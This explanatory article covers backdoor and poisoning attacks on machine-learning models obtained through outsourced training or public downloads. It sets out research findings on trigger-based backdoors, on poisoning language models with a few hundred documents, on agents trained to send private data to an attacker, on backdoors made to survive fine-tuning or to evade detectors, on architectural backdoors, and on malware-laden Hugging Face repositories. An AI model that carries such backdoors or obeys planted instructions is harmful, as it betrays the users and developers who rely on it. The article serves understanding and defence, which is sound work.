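# Poisoning through outsourced model training and unverified downloads

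## How models and applications reach their users

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, software adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model gives good answers on example data. Training a large model takes data, money and skill that few organisations have, so most people who use models get them from somebody else. Some pay a company to train, adapt or run a model on the company's computers, an arrangement known as machine-learning-as-a-service (MLaaS). Others download finished weights from a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload or download models. Many more install an application and never learn which model it uses. All of them depend on strangers, and a stranger who controls the training, the weights or the download can make the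 model misbehave or can attack the computer it runs on.

The best-known hub is Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. By August 2026 it had 2.96 million model repositories (the folders of files that uploaders publish), according to theCUBE Research. Just 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and about 86% of models have fewer than 200 downloads in total. Tampering with a popular repository would therefore reach a large share of users.

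### From data to application

Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines, reached its users by a common route. In July 2026, the company put the full weights on Hugging Face and opened the model for fine-tuning (further training on new data for a new task) on its own platform, Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Other organisations can fine-tune such weights on their private data and run the result on machines they control.

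Developers of large models scrape text and images from a wide range of public sources, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks. The owners of those web pages therefore decide what the raw data contains. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace the content they serve.

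A developer who trains a model chooses the data, the model's design and the training procedure, but also runs a great deal of code written by other people. Lohn (2021), in *Poison in the Well*, recounts how Google cut its translation product from 500,000 lines of code to 500 by switching to neural networks. Those 500 lines depend on TensorFlow, a shared library of 2.5 million lines. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured 48 open-source projects that together could take an AI system from data to deployment. The 48 projects depend on 11,508 further packages and total roughly 392 million lines.

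After training, the holder of the hub account decides what to upload under the developer's name, and the hub stores and delivers the files. Other people then repackage them, often by quantisation, which rounds the weights to a lower precision so that the model needs less memory. Whoever quantises the model creates a new file with different weights, usually under the original model's name.

Fine-tuning adds more developers between the original model and its users. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traced 146 derivatives of one IBM language model, many of them from independent developers. Some derivatives have derivatives of their own, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from the original. Anyone who downloads one of these relies on the original developer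 and on everyone who modified the model afterwards.

The application developer, the last party before the user, writes the model's standing instructions, connects it to documents and tools, and filters its output, so the finished product can behave quite differently from the model on its own. If the application calls a model on a provider's servers, the provider can also replace the model at any time. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no way for customers to go back to the earlier version. The person who installs the application controls neither the developer's choices nor the provider's model changes.

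### How much work the user hands over

"Outsourcing" covers arrangements that give a provider very different powers. Renting computers gives the provider the least. The user picks the data and the code, starts the run and keeps the weights, while the provider owns the hardware. To tamper with the model, an attacker has to get into the machine or share it. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, describe an attack on a shared server in which one customer's program exploits a hardware flaw known as rowhammer to flip bits in the memory that holds another customer's weights.

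*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a form of outsourced training in which a user with little computing power supplies a dataset and an untrusted third party carries out the whole training procedure. The user receives either the model's weights or only query access through an online service, and can test the model on held-out examples. Gao and colleagues consider this the easiest position for an attacker, because the third party has access to the data, the model and the training process.

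Fine-tuning through a provider's interface is harder to classify. On Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the customer writes the training loop on an ordinary computer and supplies the data and the loss function (the formula that scores how wrong the model's answers are). The documentation says the provider's processors then perform "the exact computation you specified". *Fine-Tuning Simplified* points out that several other companies train on a customer's data without giving the customer any control over the loop. That control is valuable to a researcher, but it offers less protection than it seems to, because the work happens on Thinking Machines' internal clusters and the customer has only the company's word that the specified computation is the one that ran. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning, which it closed to new organisations in May 2026, and its *Deprecations* page records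 that it will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027.

Users of a finished model take no part in its training and often cannot see the training data. The publisher may release no data or, as Lohn warns, may release a clean dataset alongside a model that was trained on a malicious one. Users can also combine these arrangements. For example, a firm that rents computers to fine-tune downloaded weights may run its own training carefully but know nothing about how the weights were originally trained.

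### Poisoning and backdoors

Suppose a company wants a camera that recognises employees' faces and unlocks the office door, and hires an outside firm to train the model. An engineer at that firm copies some of the employee photographs, edits a pair of black-framed glasses onto each face, labels all the copies "administrator" and trains on the mixture. The finished model recognises employees correctly. It also takes anyone in black-framed glasses for the administrator. (The glasses are an example from Gao and colleagues.)

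Poisoning is tampering with the training data or the training process so that the resulting model misbehaves. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the input property that activates it, here the glasses, is called the trigger. Let F be the model, x a photograph of a person whose correct label is y, Δ the glasses and t the label "administrator". The attacker wants F(x) = y for nearly every ordinary photograph, and F(x + Δ) = t no matter who is in the picture.

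Each half of that aim has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the model names 980 of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly, its clean accuracy is 98%. If someone then adds the glasses to the same 1,000 photographs and 970 come out as "administrator", the attack success rate is 97%. An honestly trained model might also score 98% on the ordinary photographs, and the company doesn't know about the glasses, so it has no reason to measure the attack success rate. These figures are invented, and the 97% is if anything low. Attackers who control the whole training process usually come close to 100%, and BadNets, the 2017 work that helped start this line of research, passed 99% on handwritten digits.

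Poisoning does not need a trigger. Lohn imagines a data collector who renames a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet", which makes the trained model more likely to confuse the two whenever it is shown that jet. This is crude and fairly easy to catch because the error shows up on ordinary inputs. Some writers, including Gao and colleagues, use "poisoning" only for attacks that lower a model's general accuracy and treat backdoors separately. NIST, like Cinà and colleagues, counts backdoors as one kind of poisoning, which is more useful when the concern is who had access to the training.

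The severity of these attacks depends on the threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can access, what they know and what they want. The engineer in the example wants to get a chosen person through the door without affecting anyone else. He knows everything about the model because he trained it, and he can change the photographs, labels and weights. He also needs someone to come to the door wearing glasses. NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs the model later receives. An outsider who adds a few photographs to a public collection has the same aim but is a much weaker attacker, because he can't see the model or control how it is trained.

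### Poisoned training, altered weights and packed malware

People use "malicious model" to mean a model affected by poisoned data, malicious changes to the model itself, or malicious code in its files. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, treats these as separate risks and gives a key question to ask the supplier about each. Other sources use terms more loosely. NIST, for example, defines model poisoning as control over a model's parameters, but includes a supplier adding malicious code as an example.

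When an attacker poisons a model's training, the weights contain the bad behaviour from the start, so there is no clean original to compare them with.

Unlike a model poisoned during training, a model whose weights were altered afterwards has a clean original somewhere. Gao and colleagues describe an attack in which someone downloads a published model, reconstructs substitute training data from it, retrains some of its layers to respond to a trigger, and redistributes the result. Comparing the altered copy with the original file would expose the change, provided the user knows which file is the original. A file comparison would not detect the rowhammer attack, which changes the weights in memory but not the file on disk.

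Packed malware is an ordinary harmful program distributed with a model that may itself be sound. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. The attackers behind the main campaign had appended a Windows program to the end of the model file, after the weights, in a part that the software that runs models does not read. They had also edited the chat template, the text that frames each request to the model, so that every reply opened with a command to extract and start the program, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). Users were infected only if they ran the command. The researcher also released a tool that makes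 a clean copy of such a file with the original weights, which is possible because the malware and the weights occupy different parts of the file. The tool cannot remove a backdoor created by poisoned training, because the backdoor is mixed into the same weights as the useful behaviour. The scan's count of five therefore does not indicate how many models on the hub have backdoors in their weights.

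### Hashes, signatures and four questions

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. A publisher can post a model's hash so that anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hash and compare. However, an attacker who can replace the file on a web page can often replace the hash next to it. A digital signature addresses this problem because the publisher computes it from the file using a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the secret key. Model signing applies this method to model weights. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that neither hashes nor signatures cover changes made before the model was published.

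A user can ask who made a model, whether it has changed since its makers released it, whether the declared training on the declared data produced it, and whether it behaves well.

In the door camera example, the outside firm delivers the model with a valid signature, so the company knows who made it and that nobody has changed it on the way. The backdoor is still there, because the engineer planted it before the firm signed. If the firm could also prove that it trained exactly as declared, on exactly the photographs the company sent, that would rule out the engineer's doctored copies. But if the company had gathered its photographs from a public site where an outsider had planted some with glasses and false labels, the model would still have learned the backdoor through honest training. A score of 98% on ordinary photographs doesn't show how the model behaves on photographs with the glasses.

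In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer identified a Hugging Face repository that imitated an OpenAI release (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). The repository copied the original's description almost word for word and included a script to download password-stealing malware. It had more than 200,000 downloads. A hash check against that repository would have passed, because users received exactly what the uploader had published but were wrong about who the uploader was.

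Early in 2026, attackers compromised the build system of LiteLLM, a widely used package for connecting applications to models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the release carried valid signatures because the legitimate build system had produced it. With ordinary software, an independent party can in principle detect such tampering by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing hashes. This check does not work for model training, because the order in which processors finish their work and the way they round numbers vary from run to run. These differences compound over millions of steps, so two honest runs of the same procedure end with different weights. A mismatch therefore does not show that a model was tampered with, and a backdoored model from a compromised training cluster can still carry valid signatures.

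Whether a model has a signature and a training record does not settle whether it is poisoned. An anonymous upload with neither may behave perfectly well, but a user would have to establish that from the model alone.

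## Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

The firm that trained the door camera only had to deliver a model that scored well on ordinary photographs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) shows how much a dishonest trainer can do while still meeting that requirement. In its threat model, a user gets a neural network from a trainer they do not fully trust and checks it before accepting it.

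### The acceptance test

The user chooses the network's architecture, meaning the number of layers, the size of each layer and the functions that connect them. She sends the architecture and a training dataset to the trainer, who returns a set of weights. She then tests the model on a second dataset, D_valid, which the trainer never sees, and accepts the model only if its accuracy reaches a target, a*. The target might come from her knowledge of the task, the accuracy of a simpler model she trained herself, or a service agreement with the trainer.

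Let F_adv be the attacker's model and F_hon the model that an honest trainer would have returned. F(x) is the label that a model rates most probable for input x, and A(F, D) is the accuracy of F on dataset D. Let P(x) equal 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, and let l(x) be the label that the attacker wants for x. The attacker needs

A(F_adv, D_valid) ≥ a*

and, for every x with P(x) = 1,

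F_adv(x) = l(x), where l(x) ≠ F_hon(x).

Meeting the accuracy requirement lets the model pass the user's check. The attacker has to meet it without seeing D_valid, but an honest trainer has to do the same and needs the same skill. The requirement on triggered inputs excludes errors that an honestly trained model would also make. The attacker's chosen label can be the same for every triggered input, like "administrator" in the door camera, or it can depend on the input, as when the trigger swaps two labels. Gu and colleagues also allow an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label is enough.

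Setting a higher a* would not protect the user, because D_valid contains no triggered inputs.

Because the user chooses the architecture, the trainer has to find weights that make the user's own network both perform its intended task and change its answer when the trigger appears. The trainer cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and override the answer.

Gu and colleagues also consider a user who downloads a trained model and retrains it for a new task. The attacker wants the retrained model to be accurate on the new task, but to treat inputs containing the trigger differently than a model retrained in the same way from a download without a backdoor would.

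### What a trainer can change

In this threat model the attacker can change the training procedure in any way. The simplest change is to add examples with false labels, as the engineer did with the black-framed glasses. The attacker can also adjust settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples go into a step). In some of their attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change both before the training error would settle on the doctored data.

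The trainer also chooses the order of the training examples. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which an attacker planted a backdoor by changing only the order, so someone auditing the examples and labels would find nothing wrong.

Control of the loss function is more dangerous still. To the ordinary loss on the task, a malicious trainer can add a term for failing to respond to the trigger and, as Gao and colleagues point out, a further term for anything that would alert a known detection method. In outline:

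L = L_task + λ₁ L_trigger + λ₂ L_detection

λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each added term counts. Training then favors weights that are accurate, respond to the trigger and appear normal to that detector. The trainer can also plant the backdoor by editing the finished weights by hand.

Whoever trains the model can also hide the evidence. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an employee at a fine-tuning provider who adds a backdoor to a customer's training data and removes it from the data after the run. Anyone who later compared the provider's copy of the data with the customer's would find no difference.

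An attacker who can only contribute data controls some of the examples and perhaps their labels, but not the training settings, the order of the data, the loss or the weights. If people will inspect the data, the attacker may also need examples whose labels look correct. Such an attacker usually gets one attempt, whereas a trainer can keep trying. In one comparison, Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained each attack 50 times and kept the best model, reasonably assuming that a real attacker in charge of training could do the same.

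*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) considers an attacker whose role falls between those of trainer and data contributor. Several computers fine-tune one language model together, each holding some of its layers, and the attacker controls one in the middle of the chain. He trains a backdoored copy of the whole model in advance, then gradually works the backdoor into his own layers during the shared run to make the model answer unsafe requests. The attack is harder for him than for an ordinary outsourced trainer because he never holds the whole model that the group is training.

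### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network without a backdoor classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They added copies of some images, with the trigger and new labels, to the training data and retrained the same network.

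In one set of attacks, Gu and colleagues trained networks to misclassify one chosen digit as another when the image contained a trigger, and they tested all 90 possible pairs. The networks' error rate on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and they gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered images.

In a harder version of the attack, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up, so that a 3 was labeled a 4. Average error on ordinary images was 0.50% for the honestly trained network and 0.48% for the backdoored one. The backdoored network failed to give the attacker's label on only 0.56% of triggered images. A user who had set the acceptance threshold a* at the honestly trained network's accuracy would have accepted the backdoored network.

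The digit attack still worked when triggered copies made up only 10% of the training data. A trainer can easily add that many, but 10% would be a lot for an outsider to slip into someone else's dataset.

The traffic sign experiments were closer to real use. The network had to find US signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits, 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower. Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

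Average accuracy on ordinary signs was 90.0% for the honest network and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones. A careful user might have caught a larger difference on ordinary speed-limit signs, where the honest network scored 88.3% and the network with the bomb trigger only 76.3%. A separate accuracy target for each kind of sign would therefore have been harder to pass than a single a*, but the user would have needed to know roughly what an honest network scores on each.

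### From American signs to Swedish ones

To test the download scenario, Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US network on clean images of Swedish signs. As was common at the time, they kept the early layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and retrained only the last few layers from scratch. The Swedish signs fell into five classes, rather than the three used for US signs. The trigger made the US network give a random wrong answer, so the attack would succeed if the trigger also made the Swedish network less accurate.

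The backdoor survived, but its effect was weak. A Swedish network built from a clean US network scored 72.7% on ordinary signs and 70.2% on signs with the trigger. One built from the backdoored US network scored 74.9% and 61.6%, so its score on signs with the trigger was 8.6 points lower.

Gu and colleagues then amplified the backdoor. They had found three groups of neurons in the last of the early layers that activated only when the trigger was present, and they multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by a factor k before handing the network over. With k = 20, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the clean network's 70.2%. The paper's abstract reports this 25% drop without mentioning the amplification, so readers can easily mistake it for the effect of an unamplified backdoor.

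Amplification also lowers accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs. At k = 20 it was 68.3%, more than four points below the honest network's, and at k = 100 it was 59.4%. A user who knows roughly what accuracy to expect might reject such a network. The attacker can make the Swedish network misclassify signs but cannot choose which wrong label it gives, because the user replaced the layers that produce the final label.

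### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Researchers soon extended backdoors from images to text and code. Gao and colleagues describe a backdoored code-completion tool that recommended an old and insecure encryption mode in contexts chosen by the attacker, while its other suggestions stayed much the same. Large language models seemed harder to poison because they train on so much text that even 0.1% of it is far more than most attackers could write.

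Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training text that is poisoned. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The attack counted as successful if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

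A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Larger models train on more clean data, which dilutes the poison, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out.

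Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless the request included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service.

An outsider who can only contribute data is a more serious threat than the BadNets experiments suggested, because one person can easily write 250 documents, although he still has to get them into the training set.

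The figure of 250 documents is for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could ask for. Souly and colleagues do not know whether subtler behaviour would take more. They also stopped before the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, so they did not establish that the backdoor would reach users.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives some idea of what that later training does, though its experiment used no trigger. The experiment planted comments in public discussions to make models favour one entity, such as a product, over another. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, a small model's preference for the promoted entity rose by 18.6 percentage points. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, cut the effect to 7.4 points, about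 40% of the original. In models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained after instruction tuning.

### Three ways into an agent

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as calling software tools or operating a web browser, so a backdoor in one can cause harm directly. Developers commonly train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent carrying out a task. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines three ways an attacker could interfere: supplying poisoned traces, publishing a base model that already has a backdoor, and planting instructions in a website or tool that the developer's own agent uses while recording traces.

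In most of their experiments, the malicious action was to send a user's private information to the attacker's server. They used two standard tests: τ-Bench, where an agent handles customer requests by calling tools, and WebArena, where it navigates websites.

Poisoned traces had almost no effect below a certain number and worked nearly every time above it. On τ-Bench, with about 4,000 traces in all, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 produced the malicious action in 1% of tasks, and 100 produced it in 97.1%. On WebArena, the lowest number that had any effect was 225, and with 454, about 1% of the data, the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean traces, so a developer who watched only task success would not have noticed the attack.

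The results depended heavily on the trigger and the malicious action. With 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger that read like ordinary web page text worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random-looking codes worked 8.4% of the time. When the malicious action was to send the browser to the attacker's website, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which somebody would probably notice. Leaking data is easier to hide because the agent can then continue its task.

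An attacker can poison a model without access to its training data by planting instructions on a website. In one experiment, the developer trained a smaller model on traces recorded by a strong "teacher" agent. The attacker hid instructions in a tool or web pages that the teacher encountered. Whenever the teacher complied, the trace recorded the resulting leak as if it were part of the task. After training on these traces, the smaller model followed the same hidden instructions in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and 91.7% of WebArena tasks.

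Hidden instructions can mislead an agent even if nobody has poisoned its training, an attack known as prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues therefore tried the same text on the smaller agent before training it on the poisoned traces. The text worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, so a fair part of the 91.7% on the web tasks came from a weakness the agent already had.

### When clean fine-tuning leaves a backdoor in place

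Boisvert and colleagues found that fine-tuning a downloaded, backdoored base model on clean data did little to remove the backdoor. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench. On WebArena it worked every time, although the clean data there came from the same source as the poisoned data.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, got a very different result with agents that repair software. In their attack, a certain comment in a program's code made the agent upload a file of passwords and keys. This worked every time in the models as released. They then trained the models further, as an innocent developer might, first on clean examples for 3,000 steps and then with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a good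 score. They repeated the process with backdoors they had strengthened before release.

| Model size | Plain backdoor, after fine-tuning | Plain backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

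Fine-tuning removed most of the plain backdoor, and reinforcement learning then barely changed what remained. Boisvert and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning had no effect on their backdoor. Task success on τ-Bench rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%. This makes sense because the trigger never appeared during that training and the score depended only on the task. In one of Zhan and colleagues' other tests, attack success rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test cases, that could easily be chance.

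Clean training can weaken a backdoor without ever meeting the trigger because each step moves weights that the backdoor also uses. Zhan and colleagues describe the effect of one step with a short formula. Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's response to the trigger. G_bd is its gradient, the direction in which a change to the weights would raise that loss fastest. G_cl is the corresponding gradient for the loss on clean data, and η is the size of the step. A step of clean training moves the weights by −ηG_cl, so to a first approximation

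L_bd(after) ≈ L_bd(before) − η (G_bd · G_cl).

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive, and the developer strengthens the backdoor simply by training on clean data. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and each step wears the backdoor away. Suppose that the backdoor loss starts at 0.10, η is 0.01 and the dot product is −2. One step raises the loss to 0.12. (These numbers are invented.)

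A backdoor's survival should therefore depend on its initial strength and on how well it fits with the training that follows. Zhan and colleagues tested this by making variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with about the same fit, the weakest backdoors kept a 23% success rate after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. Better fit also generally helped, but less consistently. The strengthened backdoors in the table came from an extra round of training before release, meant to improve both strength and fit. The attacker needed to know what kind of task the developer planned and what software would run the agent, but did not need the developer's data.

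The strengthened attack looks less alarming in the largest model. Before tampering, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 test problems (34%). With the plain backdoor it solved 20 (7%), and after all the later training the plain and strengthened versions both solved about 5%. Zhan and colleagues compare the strengthened version with the plain one, and by that comparison strengthening the backdoor doesn't reduce performance. But a developer who knew the original model's score would have rejected either version under the a* test.

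Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, pursue the same idea by choosing the trigger instead of adjusting the weights. They search for trigger words whose gradients align with the clean task's. In one test, the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. An ordinary trigger, with a gradient similarity of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 100% success to 70% after clean fine-tuning on the same task. A trigger chosen to reach 0.60 stayed at 100%.

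The formula does not fully explain this result. A similarity of 0.20 is positive, so clean training should have helped the ordinary trigger slightly, but the trigger lost nearly a third of its success. Cui and colleagues measured gradients only at the model's last layer, and the formula describes one small training step, while fine-tuning takes thousands. The formula is a reasonable guide to what helps a backdoor last, but a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop training.

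It is still unclear why Boisvert and colleagues saw backdoors fade so little under clean training when Zhan and colleagues saw them fade so much. The two studies used different tasks, triggers and clean data, and nobody has yet changed these one at a time. Souly and colleagues found a similar discrepancy on a smaller scale. Their backdoors all worked almost perfectly at first, but faded at different speeds under clean training depending on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

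The choice of which layers to retrain also matters. In the Swedish sign test, the user did not retrain the early layers, which contained the neurons that recognised the trigger. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored network for German traffic signs on Belgian ones, a BadNets backdoor faded slowly, but one made by editing weights directly disappeared after a single pass through the data. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore offers some protection against a careless attacker, but a developer cannot tell from the fine-tuning itself whether the attacker was careless.

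### Backdoors in the architecture

A developer who distrusts somebody's weights can keep only the code that defines the network and train it from scratch. This removes any backdoor in the weights, but Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that a backdoor can instead be built into the network's design.

One backdoor uses an added connection that carries the input image directly to a late layer of the network. The connection applies a fixed calculation whose result is near zero for ordinary pictures and very large for pictures containing a small black-and-white checkerboard. The network adds this result to the late layer's normal values. Usually this changes nothing, but when the checkerboard is present, the result outweighs those values. The calculation contains no weights, so retraining doesn't change it.

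Bober-Irizar and colleagues gave such a network random weights and trained it honestly to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. Adding the checkerboard trigger to images cut its accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing, and in their examples the network identified everyone as Will Smith. After the same retraining, networks that had held backdoors in their weights responded to the trigger no more than a clean network did.

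*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports a similar comparison by Langford and colleagues on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. When they retrained the models from fresh weights on clean data, an architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while a BadNets backdoor worked less than 2% of the time.

This attack lies outside the original BadNets threat model, in which the user specifies the architecture. It becomes possible when people copy model definitions from public code, which they do very often. A compiler converts a finished model into a form that particular hardware can run, and Childress and colleagues describe how a malicious one could add the extra branch after training, when the published code looks clean. They also describe how an attacker could tamper with software that designs architectures automatically.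 Bober-Irizar and colleagues used such software to search for backdoored designs, but the backdoors it found were weak and disappeared within a few rounds of fine-tuning.

The designer of the basic version doesn't know what the later weights will be, so he can wreck the model's answers but can't easily choose them. The trigger also needs a path from input to output that training cannot alter. Anyone who inspects the design and knows what to look for can see this path, but in a user study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added part.

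*Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (Miah and Bi, 2024) presents a later architectural backdoor, built for language models. An added module detects trigger words and then disturbs the model's layers with random noise. Miah and Bi report that the backdoor survives both fine-tuning and retraining.

Providers often process several customers' requests together in a batch to save computing time. Küchler and Petrov (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, show that a change to the model's architecture can let information pass between requests in the same batch. One customer can then read another's inputs and outputs or control the answers the other receives. As a remedy, they offer a check of the model's design that can prove that requests in a batch do not affect one another.

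There is little evidence so far that anyone uses architectural backdoors in real attacks. The security company Protect AI has scanned models on Hugging Face and flagged some for branches that resemble these backdoors. Childress and colleagues call these cases suspicious but unconfirmed, because nobody has publicly shown that such a branch can be triggered.

### Tampering that never touches the model

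An attacker can also change a model's replies without altering its weights or architecture. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that uses two kinds of file that often come with a model. A wrapper is code that prepares each request and formats the reply, and metadata files hold settings that the wrapper reads. In the attack, the wrapper contains a hidden marker and the metadata contains values that match it. When both are in place, the wrapper changes the model's reply before the user sees it. Someone who examined either file by itself might see nothing odd. Despite the paper's title, this isn't poisoning as defined here, because nobody tampered with the model's training or weights.

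Arif and colleagues tested the attack on fifteen models, some downloadable and some commercial, such as GPT-5.4 mini, using harmless changes such as adding a banner to the reply. In the five models they examined most closely, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. Scanning the files, filtering the output or signing only the model reduced this to between 68% and 82%. The number of models tested is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few lines of wrapper code, rather than the model, made the change each time.

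The attack is also harder to carry out than these rates suggest. The wrapper acts only if it finds a secret key in the settings of the computer where it runs, and the published files do not contain that key. An attacker who uploads the files would still have to get the key onto the victim's machine. A cruder wrapper could work without a key but would be easier to spot.

Neither retraining the model nor perfectly testing its weights would help against this attack. Signing works if the signature covers the model, wrapper and metadata, and if the user has a trustworthy original to check against.

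## Why testing cannot show that a returned model is clean

Suppose that a share p of all possible test inputs carries the trigger, and a user tests the model on n inputs picked at random. Each input misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one of them contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each test independently has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the backdoor, a user who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of triggering it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million tests.

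The user also has to notice when a test input sets off the backdoor. A model with 98% clean accuracy gets about 200 of 10,000 ordinary inputs wrong, and one more wrong answer looks like the rest. Even a trigger that appeared in one input per thousand would add about ten errors, which is within the normal variation of such a test.

An attacker therefore wants a rare trigger. Black-framed glasses are a poor trigger for the door camera because many people wear them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to make p so small that no feasible number of tests would help, and how to stop anyone else from working out the trigger.

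### A trigger that only its owner can make

In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company plants a backdoor and secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few details of their application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

A simple version of the backdoor uses a checksum. The attacker divides an input's numbers into n groups and notes whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. The backdoor activates only if all n results match a secret list. For any input, the chance of a match is 2^−n. With 128 groups, a tester who had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding a match. To activate it, the attacker needs to change at most one number per group, plus one more to choose the model's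 answer.

Anyone who reads the network can find the secret list, however, and anyone who collects enough doctored inputs can work it out. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replaced the checksum with a digital signature. They treat each input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a stretch σ long enough to hold a signature. If h is the original model, the backdoored model h̃ is

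h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y),

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The model contains only the public key that checks signatures. The attacker keeps the secret key and uses it to sign whichever applications he likes.

Without the secret key, nobody can find even one input in a realistic amount of time on which h and h̃ differ. The two models will therefore get the same score on any test set the bank can put together, including one designed to probe for odd behaviour. Buying doctored applications doesn't help either, because a signature on one application doesn't work on another, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

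The construction works for any classifier, however the trainer produced it. It assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nearly all modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The input must also have room for a signature, typically several hundred bits. A photograph has plenty of room, but a short loan form may not.

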